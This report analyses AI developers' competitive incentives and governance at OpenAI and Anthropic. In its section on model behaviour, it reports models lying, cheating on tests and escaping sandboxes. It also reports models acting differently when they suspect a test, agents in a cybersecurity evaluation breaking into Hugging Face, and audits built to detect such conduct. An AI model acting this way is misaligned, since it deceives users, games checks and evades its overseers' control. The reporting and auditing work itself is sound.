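In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, with each unit of its rival's. Firms that are "pacing" advance at the same speed as safety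 knowledge, *g*, and run no risk.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster that racing firms would face.

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.** This figure is the extra profit growth that both get when both race. If the hazard is smaller, racing beats pacing even for the two of them together.
- **Between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or pace.** Both would be better off pacing, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that never slows down.
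- **Above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.** Even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by pausing for a while, since the safe interval is worth more than the lead it gives up.

If *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh use these values, with a hazard of 0.9, in an example where one firm is slightly ahead and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. The leader does better by slowing down if it expects the rival to then slow down too. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down gives it 0.3396 per unit of its current profit and racing gives it 0.3448, so it races. Two identical industries could therefore end up with firms slowing down in one and racing in the other, because of what each firm expects its rival to do.

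Armstrong and colleagues' model could not produce this result because its teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying level with safety.

Even when the risk of disaster is high, a firm whose AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety may keep racing, because catching up on safety would take too long a pause. Fear of disaster therefore restrains firms best early on, while the gap between capability and safety is small.

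Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, six months after building it. If *g* is one half, the firm can race secretly for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Pacing can survive any delay between building and deploying when the hazard is high, but only a short enough delay when the hazard is in the middle range. When the hazard is low, no amount of openness can sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, report on their unreleased systems.

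All this depends on how dangerous the firms think racing is. The firms in the model agree on where the limit of safety is and how fast risk grows beyond it. Real developers disagree about both, and one that believes the risk is low will race whether or not it is right.

A developer also can't lose more than it has. Anthropic is valued at around $1.5 trillion, so a disaster costing $15 trillion would be no worse for its shareholders than one that just wiped out the company. Many other harms are too small to threaten a developer's survival. The attacks in the earlier release example would cost the developer $10 billion, which would hurt a company of Anthropic's size but not bankrupt it.

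Struggling companies have less to lose and less money to spend on precautions. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went together with more accidents and incidents, especially at smaller carriers. This supports the claim that profit can pay for safety. It offers less support for competition, which tends to reduce profits. But US airlines' accident rates kept falling after the government stopped controlling fares in 1978 and left federal safety rules in force.

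Frontier developers don't fit this comparison well. OpenAI's losses would put it among the financially weakest airlines, but it can raise tens of billions from investors, so it has money for testing. It may run short if investors lose patience. Airlines also have an unusually strong reason to be careful, since a crash kills their customers and crew, makes the news within hours, and leads to a public investigation that usually finds the cause.

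### Whether competition has made models better behaved

The evidence so far has come from theory and other industries. Turning to AI itself, Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

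His evidence comes from automated audits. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that is about to be shut down, and talks to the tested model over many turns, trying to elicit deception, sabotage or help with a crime. A separate judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic's tool for this, Petri, is free for anyone to use. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's results from April 2026, gives its model Mythos Preview a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

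Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from that May, and that Opus 4.5, from November, was better again. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5's score on a metric that Leike calls very imperfect but the best there is.

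The scores improved, but that doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Leike credits simple additions to the training data, which any developer that wanted a better model could have made. Some of the bad behaviour also came from the push for more capable models, so competition may have helped cause the problem as well as fix it. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score, and several of the first models this produced lied to users or cheated on software tests. Rinehart also calls xAI "a different story altogether", though it sells to much the same customers as the other developers.

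Results since then have been less steady. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored about the same as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, according to the Mythos 5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model. In July, Opus 5 became the company's best-aligned model so far, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). In September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

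Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit instructions or to claim falsely that it had finished a task, both faults that paying customers notice. But it was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, and more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when its instructions asked for this and the harm seemed low. The business that deploys a model usually writes those instructions, while the people misled are outside the business. A developer that listened mainly to its customers would produce this pattern. One release isn't enough to show that Anthropic did so, though, and Mythos Preview had improved sharply on misuse a few months earlier.

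Anthropic's models improved greatly on another test, which put them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and November's Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The 5.2 models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, so some of the drop may come from models behaving well when they think they are being watched. Leike had estimated that such awareness played only a minor part in the progress of 2025.

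Better scores have not meant lower risk. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about how its models behave. It also acknowledged that its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. Anthropic has since written that it is still hard to find the most concerning behaviours before release. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating but noted that the new model is better at acting covertly.

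A model can be both better behaved and more dangerous, because people give a more capable model more to do. Even with a fall in the escape rate from 39% to 3.1%, the number of escapes would rise by more than half if users gave the model twenty times as many tasks of that kind, and each escape could do more damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that alignment across the field has improved along with capabilities, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

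A more basic doubt concerns what developers reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models pursue something like apparent success at a task, mainly because of poor incentives in training. Customers may reinforce this, because they can often tell whether a finished report looks right but less often whether it is right, so they will pay for wrong reports that look right until they discover the errors.

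### How far good practice spreads

Rinehart's claim is about what developers do on average. The main objection to relying on a race to the top is that, for some dangers, the worst developer matters more than the average. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made this objection in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). He accepts that rivals push each other to fix faults that annoy customers, but argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices the "adoption problem".

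His example is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and defenders of the race to the top often point out that other companies followed. Meta published its own 17 months later. If training costs had kept growing at their earlier pace, the cost of training a frontier model would have risen about three and a half times in that period.

One developer that is slow to reduce its risk limits how far the total risk of disaster can fall. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. If four of them cut their risk by nine-tenths and the fifth does nothing, the combined chance falls to about 1.4%, most of it from the fifth. It can't fall below 1%, however careful the other four become. A slow developer matters less for everyday harms, because the customers of the four careful developers get the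 full benefit of that care whatever the fifth does.

Some safety practices spread quickly. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found none of the models egregiously misaligned, though all behaved in concerning ways in some simulated situations. A developer gives up little by sharing a tool like Petri, and a rival that adopts it gets a better product. Practices that delay a release or turn customers away spread less easily, because the first companies to adopt them lose business to those that don't.

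Weaker safety standards can also spread from one company to another. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both written into their policies that they might do less on safety if competitors did less. Adler proposes to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for every frontier developer, which would also protect companies that are already careful from being undercut. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety spending, but a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market, and any benefits of its product are then lost.

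### Revenue, research and the cost of waiting

The case for the market also rests on safety, because safety research on frontier models requires access to the models and the chips to run them, and the developers have both. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers and looked for ways to train out faults such as deception and flattery. Their best method preserved the model's abilities, still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat ideas from experienced researchers. A university or charity would struggle to pay for work like this at scale.

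Commercial pressure also gives developers a reason to make safeguards interfere less with legitimate use. Anthropic sells its strongest model in a general version, Fable, with filters that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and most biology research. It could not responsibly sell the model to everyone without these filters, but it annoys legitimate users if the filters work badly. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. However, customers complain less whether a filter has become more precise or just more lenient, and they have little reason to check which has happened.

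Prices are falling as well. Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that it matched or beat the older model on tests of long coding tasks at about half the cost per task. A developer with no rivals would also want to cut its costs, but it would be under less pressure to pass the savings on to customers.

Getting a capable AI system sooner can prevent harm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has used successive Claude models to find security flaws, and it told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the number found in comparable searches. Each month without the tool leaves those flaws open to anyone else who finds them. The same ability helps attackers, so the benefit depends on defenders getting it first, which favors a controlled early release over an unrestricted one.

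Rinehart bases a broader argument on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance what is safe and that societies find out by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, halting because the next step might be dangerous also prevents people from learning how to manage the danger. This reasoning holds for faults like ChatGPT's flattery, but not for a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it.

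Delaying AI could still lead to many deaths, as a rough calculation illustrates. If advanced AI would eventually save a million lives a year through better medicine, a one-year delay would lose a million lives. Even eliminating the risk of an accident that would kill 10,000 people could not justify that delay. If the risk is that all eight billion people die, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

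This counts only people alive now and gives no weight to income or knowledge. It also assumes that the extra year reduces the danger, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does. In Gan's model, safety research continues during a slowdown, so waiting helps a great deal. But if a slowdown cut the revenue that pays for safety research, or handed the lead to a less careful developer, a year of waiting might reduce the danger very little.

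The four claims differ most in whose losses the developer has to take into account.

| Source of pressure | Harms it can reduce | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' demand | Errors and false reports that the buyer notices and suffers from | Harm to third parties, faults that users like, and faults that nobody can see before buying |
| The developer's own losses | Disasters that would ruin the developer, if it believes they are likely | Damage beyond what the company is worth, and risks it underestimates |
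| Copying by rivals | Faults with cheap fixes that also improve the product | Dangers that a single careless developer can cause |
| Revenue and earlier access | Faults that research can find and correct, and harms that better AI would prevent | Irreversible mistakes, and problems that take longer to solve than the next model takes to build |

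## Nonprofit control of an AI company: what happened at OpenAI

Customers and investors give an AI developer little reason to prevent harm to people who are neither. OpenAI's founders tried to provide one by putting a charity in charge, and the company's history is the main evidence on whether that can work.

### How a charity can control a company

A US nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can charge for its services and own a business, but its directors must use its assets for a stated charitable purpose and cannot take a share of its earnings. When a nonprofit controls a company, its board can overrule the company's managers if profit conflicts with the charitable purpose. Outside investors may receive part of the company's profits, but they usually have no say in who sits on the nonprofit's board.

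A charity has no shareholders to hold its directors to their duty, so that job falls mainly to state attorneys general. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where its founders incorporated it, and California, where it keeps nearly all its charitable assets. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the legal scholar Rose Chan Loui explains that an attorney general can remove directors who neglect the charity's purpose. Financial penalties are less of a threat because directors' insurance covers most failures short of total negligence.

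### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI (2015) promised in its founding announcement that December to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, worried that Google would otherwise build the most powerful AI first. The promise also helped OpenAI hire. Chan Loui recounts that Brockman offered ten researchers jobs at salaries far below what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted.

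Donors eventually gave $130.5 million, including $38 million from Musk. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions for computing power and created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary if they accepted that the mission came first. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

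The cap did little to reduce commercial pressure before investors reached it. An early investor who put in $1 billion could collect $100 billion before the cap took effect, and until then gained as much from faster growth as an ordinary shareholder would. Most of the protection against commercial pressure therefore had to come from the board. The staff who built OpenAI's products now worked for the subsidiary and could own part of it, so they too stood to lose money if the board slowed the business down.

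### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board used its greatest power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make other employees stay. Most of them threatened to leave, and investors pressed hard for his return. Microsoft had no vote, but it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, so employees could leave without much risk to their careers. Even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few people left to run it, and much of the company's expertise would have passed to a firm with no duty to the nonprofit's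 charitable purpose.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified to concerns about his truthfulness, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, so the crisis was not a case of a safety board losing to profit. Nobody knows whether more of the staff would have supported the board if it had been trying to stop one.

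A chief executive's honesty still matters for safety because part-time directors learn about a risky model mainly from the managers they are supposed to oversee. A board that cannot trust those managers cannot supervise safety. The board acted on that kind of doubt but could not enforce its decision.

### Why OpenAI wanted a new structure

The new board concluded that the mission needed far more money than donors could give. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, more than its estimated spending on research compute for the whole year. The money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, in which investors could own shares without a cap on profits. Investors had no vote on whether to keep the original nonprofit structure, but these terms made it expensive for the board to do so. Chan Loui said that OpenAI at first had two years to restructure, and that a later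 funding round moved the deadline up to the end of 2025.

Under the first plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business and become a foundation that made grants for health, education and science. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, offers some support for this argument, since it holds that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that nonprofit status had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. Bethany McLean, a co-host of the Chicago Booth Review discussion, said that if OpenAI shut down, others would go on building AI.

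Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, argued that this confuses building advanced AI with making sure it benefits everyone. Only the second is OpenAI's legal purpose. If a careful project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and start helping it. On this view, falling behind a rival would not by itself mean the mission had failed, and no price could compensate the public for losing control over how OpenAI develops AI.

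The letter is right about the legal purpose, but a charity with no frontier model would have had much less influence over the industry. Staying at the frontier is worth the weaker controls only if OpenAI is more careful than the company that would otherwise take its place. In the race models described earlier, adding another well-funded lab usually makes the race more dangerous, and that would count against OpenAI's presence too.

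Luigi Zingales, an economist and the discussion's other host, objected that the nonprofit's control costs investors money only when it stops the company from doing something profitable but bad for humanity, which is exactly when the public needs that control. Investors could have wanted it gone for a more ordinary reason, since they had just watched a board dismiss a successful chief executive without warning. But they proved willing to invest with the nonprofit in control. After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge, and SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring.

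### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, so the nonprofit gave up its claim on the most extreme profits, which its founders had said no single group of investors should have. Suppose an early investor's $1 billion stake grew to $300 billion. Under the old terms, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $200 billion. Under the new terms, the investor keeps it all. In return, the nonprofit owns shares that pay off even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The nonprofit itself held about $30 million before the restructuring, by Chan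 Loui's account, and its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but controls who sits on its board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to settle the state's review, the Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or give other shareholders a vote on directors. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation, therefore overstates the loss by taking the 26% stake to mean that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

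The Foundation keeps these powers only as long as it holds the special shares, and its board can give them up. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. The agreement gives him time to go to court but does not let him veto the change.

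On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the first plan.

Other conversions have left charities with more. When Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California, became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation. Chan Loui suggests a different remedy, separating the nonprofit completely from OpenAI and paying it the full value of what it gave up. As an independent foundation, it would have less direct power over OpenAI, but it would be much freer to disagree with the company and could support whichever developer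 it trusted most, including one of OpenAI's rivals.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power over the company's directors is useful only if the Foundation is willing to use it against the company, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The California agreement requires the head of the Safety and Security Committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. It also gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only on that board.

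Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, filled that place on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He can also attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum and its timing public relations. The appointment came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Whatever the motive, Christiano brings expertise in AI risk that most company directors lack.

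If the Foundation's eleven directors decide by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four others to dismiss anyone from the company's board. Those four would also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on colleagues or on themselves. The overlap matters less in law on safety questions, because the directors must put the mission first on both boards. It also keeps the Foundation's directors well informed about the business, but it gives them no distance from decisions they helped to make.

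Some directors also have outside business ties to OpenAI. The two who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to an update by Not For Private Gain (2026) on how well OpenAI has kept to the agreement. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, a director as well as chief executive, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

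### Who can stop a release

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI employees, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is outside this chain of command, can require changes or halt a release even when a model falls within the company's risk thresholds.

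In the release example at the start of this report, a model scored just below the threshold but might have recognised the test. OpenAI's chief executive could launch such a model without breaking the company's policy. The committee could still insist on another month of testing, but only if it learned that the score was in doubt.

The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a launch needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters because the committee's members are part-time directors, who could easily miss a problem that nobody brings to them.

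The committee does use its power. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than a clause in an agreement, but he did not explain the risks or say how long the delays lasted. Even if the company accepts short delays when it has little to lose, the committee may not be able to hold back a major product for months.

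The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different weakness, because the models involved were still in training and testing. As early as May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed agents from supposedly separate tests communicating with each other, but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

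A power to halt releases could not have prevented this. The committee also has authority over the development of models, so it might have stopped the tests if it had known about them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee was aware of them. According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public sign that the Foundation has any staff to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

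### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, shortened this to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The article in The Conversation takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety.

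The shorter wording in the new tax filing had been in OpenAI's articles of incorporation since April 2020. A charity's articles define its legal purpose, so the 2025 restructuring did not remove safety from OpenAI's purpose.

The wording still makes the California agreement hard to enforce. Directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone, but the mission does not mention safety. A director could argue in good faith that humanity benefits most from an early release. The rule forbids directors to delay or hurry a model for the sake of shareholders, but it leaves them to decide how much danger is acceptable.

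### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to get a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He left its board in 2018, founded the rival company xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use his donations for the charitable purpose he gave them for, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone.

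OpenAI replied that its mission had not changed and that a nonprofit board was still in charge. It also argued that Musk's gifts had come with no promise to remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports testimony from two law professors who saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which they said had created great value for the nonprofit. Their testimony answers the complaint that the charity lost money, but it doesn't settle whether the charity lost control of something it was supposed to protect.

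On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He could not rely on harm from before a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form asked about the time limit first. Once the jurors found a claim too late, they did not have to consider whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The verdict therefore does not settle that question. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as her own.

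Musk announced that he would appeal, but he had no automatic right to do so yet because the case had no final judgment. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still before the same court. He asked the judge to enter a separate judgment on the charitable claims. According to Mondaq, as of August 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed an appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. xAI has filed an appeal against OpenAI, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

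Even a successful appeal might only overturn the finding on the time limit and send the charitable question back for trial. The attorneys general could also raise that question. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing important, and he reserved all his other rights. Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. His office also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026.

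## Benefit corporations and mission trusts: Anthropic's structure and its limits

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before starting their own company in 2021. They set it up as a for-profit company without a charity in charge. Its legal form lets directors give up profit for the public's sake, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of those directors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he said it could not.

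### What the law requires of directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

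Delaware law does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest meet the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision, and very few decisions fail that test. In the release example at the start of this report, launching a week ahead of a rival made the developer $400 million better off and everyone taken together $500 million worse off. Directors of a benefit corporation could lawfully vote to wait, or to launch if they had considered the danger and honestly thought early access was worth it.

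The benefit corporation form therefore permits caution without requiring much of it. Directors of an ordinary company can often justify caution too, by arguing that it is good for the business in the long run. The difference is clearest when the company is being sold for cash. An ordinary Delaware board must then generally seek the best price, while a benefit corporation's board can accept a lower price from a more careful buyer.

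Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, going public cut the stake needed to sue from $30 billion to $2 million. A small charity could now buy enough shares to sue, though it would still have to show that the directors' decision was one that no sensible person would approve. Someone harmed by the company's AI could bring an ordinary injury claim but could not sue to enforce the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

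Delaware's benefit corporation law gives the state no role in enforcing directors' duty to balance profit with other interests. The attorney general has only general powers over companies, such as asking a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused it. That is far too drastic for a dispute about one AI model. Nevada's corporate law lets the state or a shareholder ask a court to stop a company from acting outside the purposes in its articles. But if a company's purpose is to build AI, a careless release might not fall outside that purpose.

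A company can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, dropping it requires a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, with five classes of stock. Anthropic sets out their rights in the filing:

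| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
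| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust is a mission trust, a body that holds power over a company's board to protect the company's purpose and has no financial stake in the company. It is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They appoint and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a group that drifted from the mission could keep reappointing itself. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

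*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains the original design, in which the trust's share of the board grew gradually. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a negligent trustee. Anthropic's trust is meant to benefit humanity, which cannot sue, so its trustees answer mainly to one another and to whoever has the power to change the trust.

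The founders hold their power through a single share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can direct a majority of the general vote and use it to elect the other three directors. Because the share carries no right to profits, the founders can give away their ordinary shares and keep control. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each owned more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September, so they gain a great deal from a higher share price until they give those shares away.

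### How these powers can end

The founders lose their special vote once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. This gives the company some protection from a takeover after the founders have left, because a hostile investor could not replace most of the board in a single annual election.

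The trust's power has no end date, but others can change it. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) did not find this rule in the company's charter in early October and concluded that it must be in the trust's governing agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On October 22, four days before the public filing, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's influence as enormous and its terms as undisclosed.

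Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the power to overrule has moved from outside investors towards insiders. This protects the mission from those investors, but it weakens the trust as a check on management, because two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. Changing the structure still takes substantial agreement among several parties, so the founders cannot abolish the trust whenever they disagree with it.

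### A contested release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic owns the model in the release example. The chief executive wants to launch it in a week without the extra month of testing, and some directors have heard that the safety score is in doubt.

The board has general authority over the company, so a majority of directors could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. But it is unclear whether the chief executive would have to bring the decision to the board. Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a question. At OpenAI, by contrast, the nonprofit's safety committee has an explicit right to halt a release.

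If the board did vote, the three directors elected outside the trust might support the launch. Two of them are likely to be the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If all three supported it, the board would delay the launch only if all four directors chosen by the trust voted to do so.

An empty seat would matter even more because the board could then split three to three. When loops described the board in October, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the person who wanted to launch would have decided the vote. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

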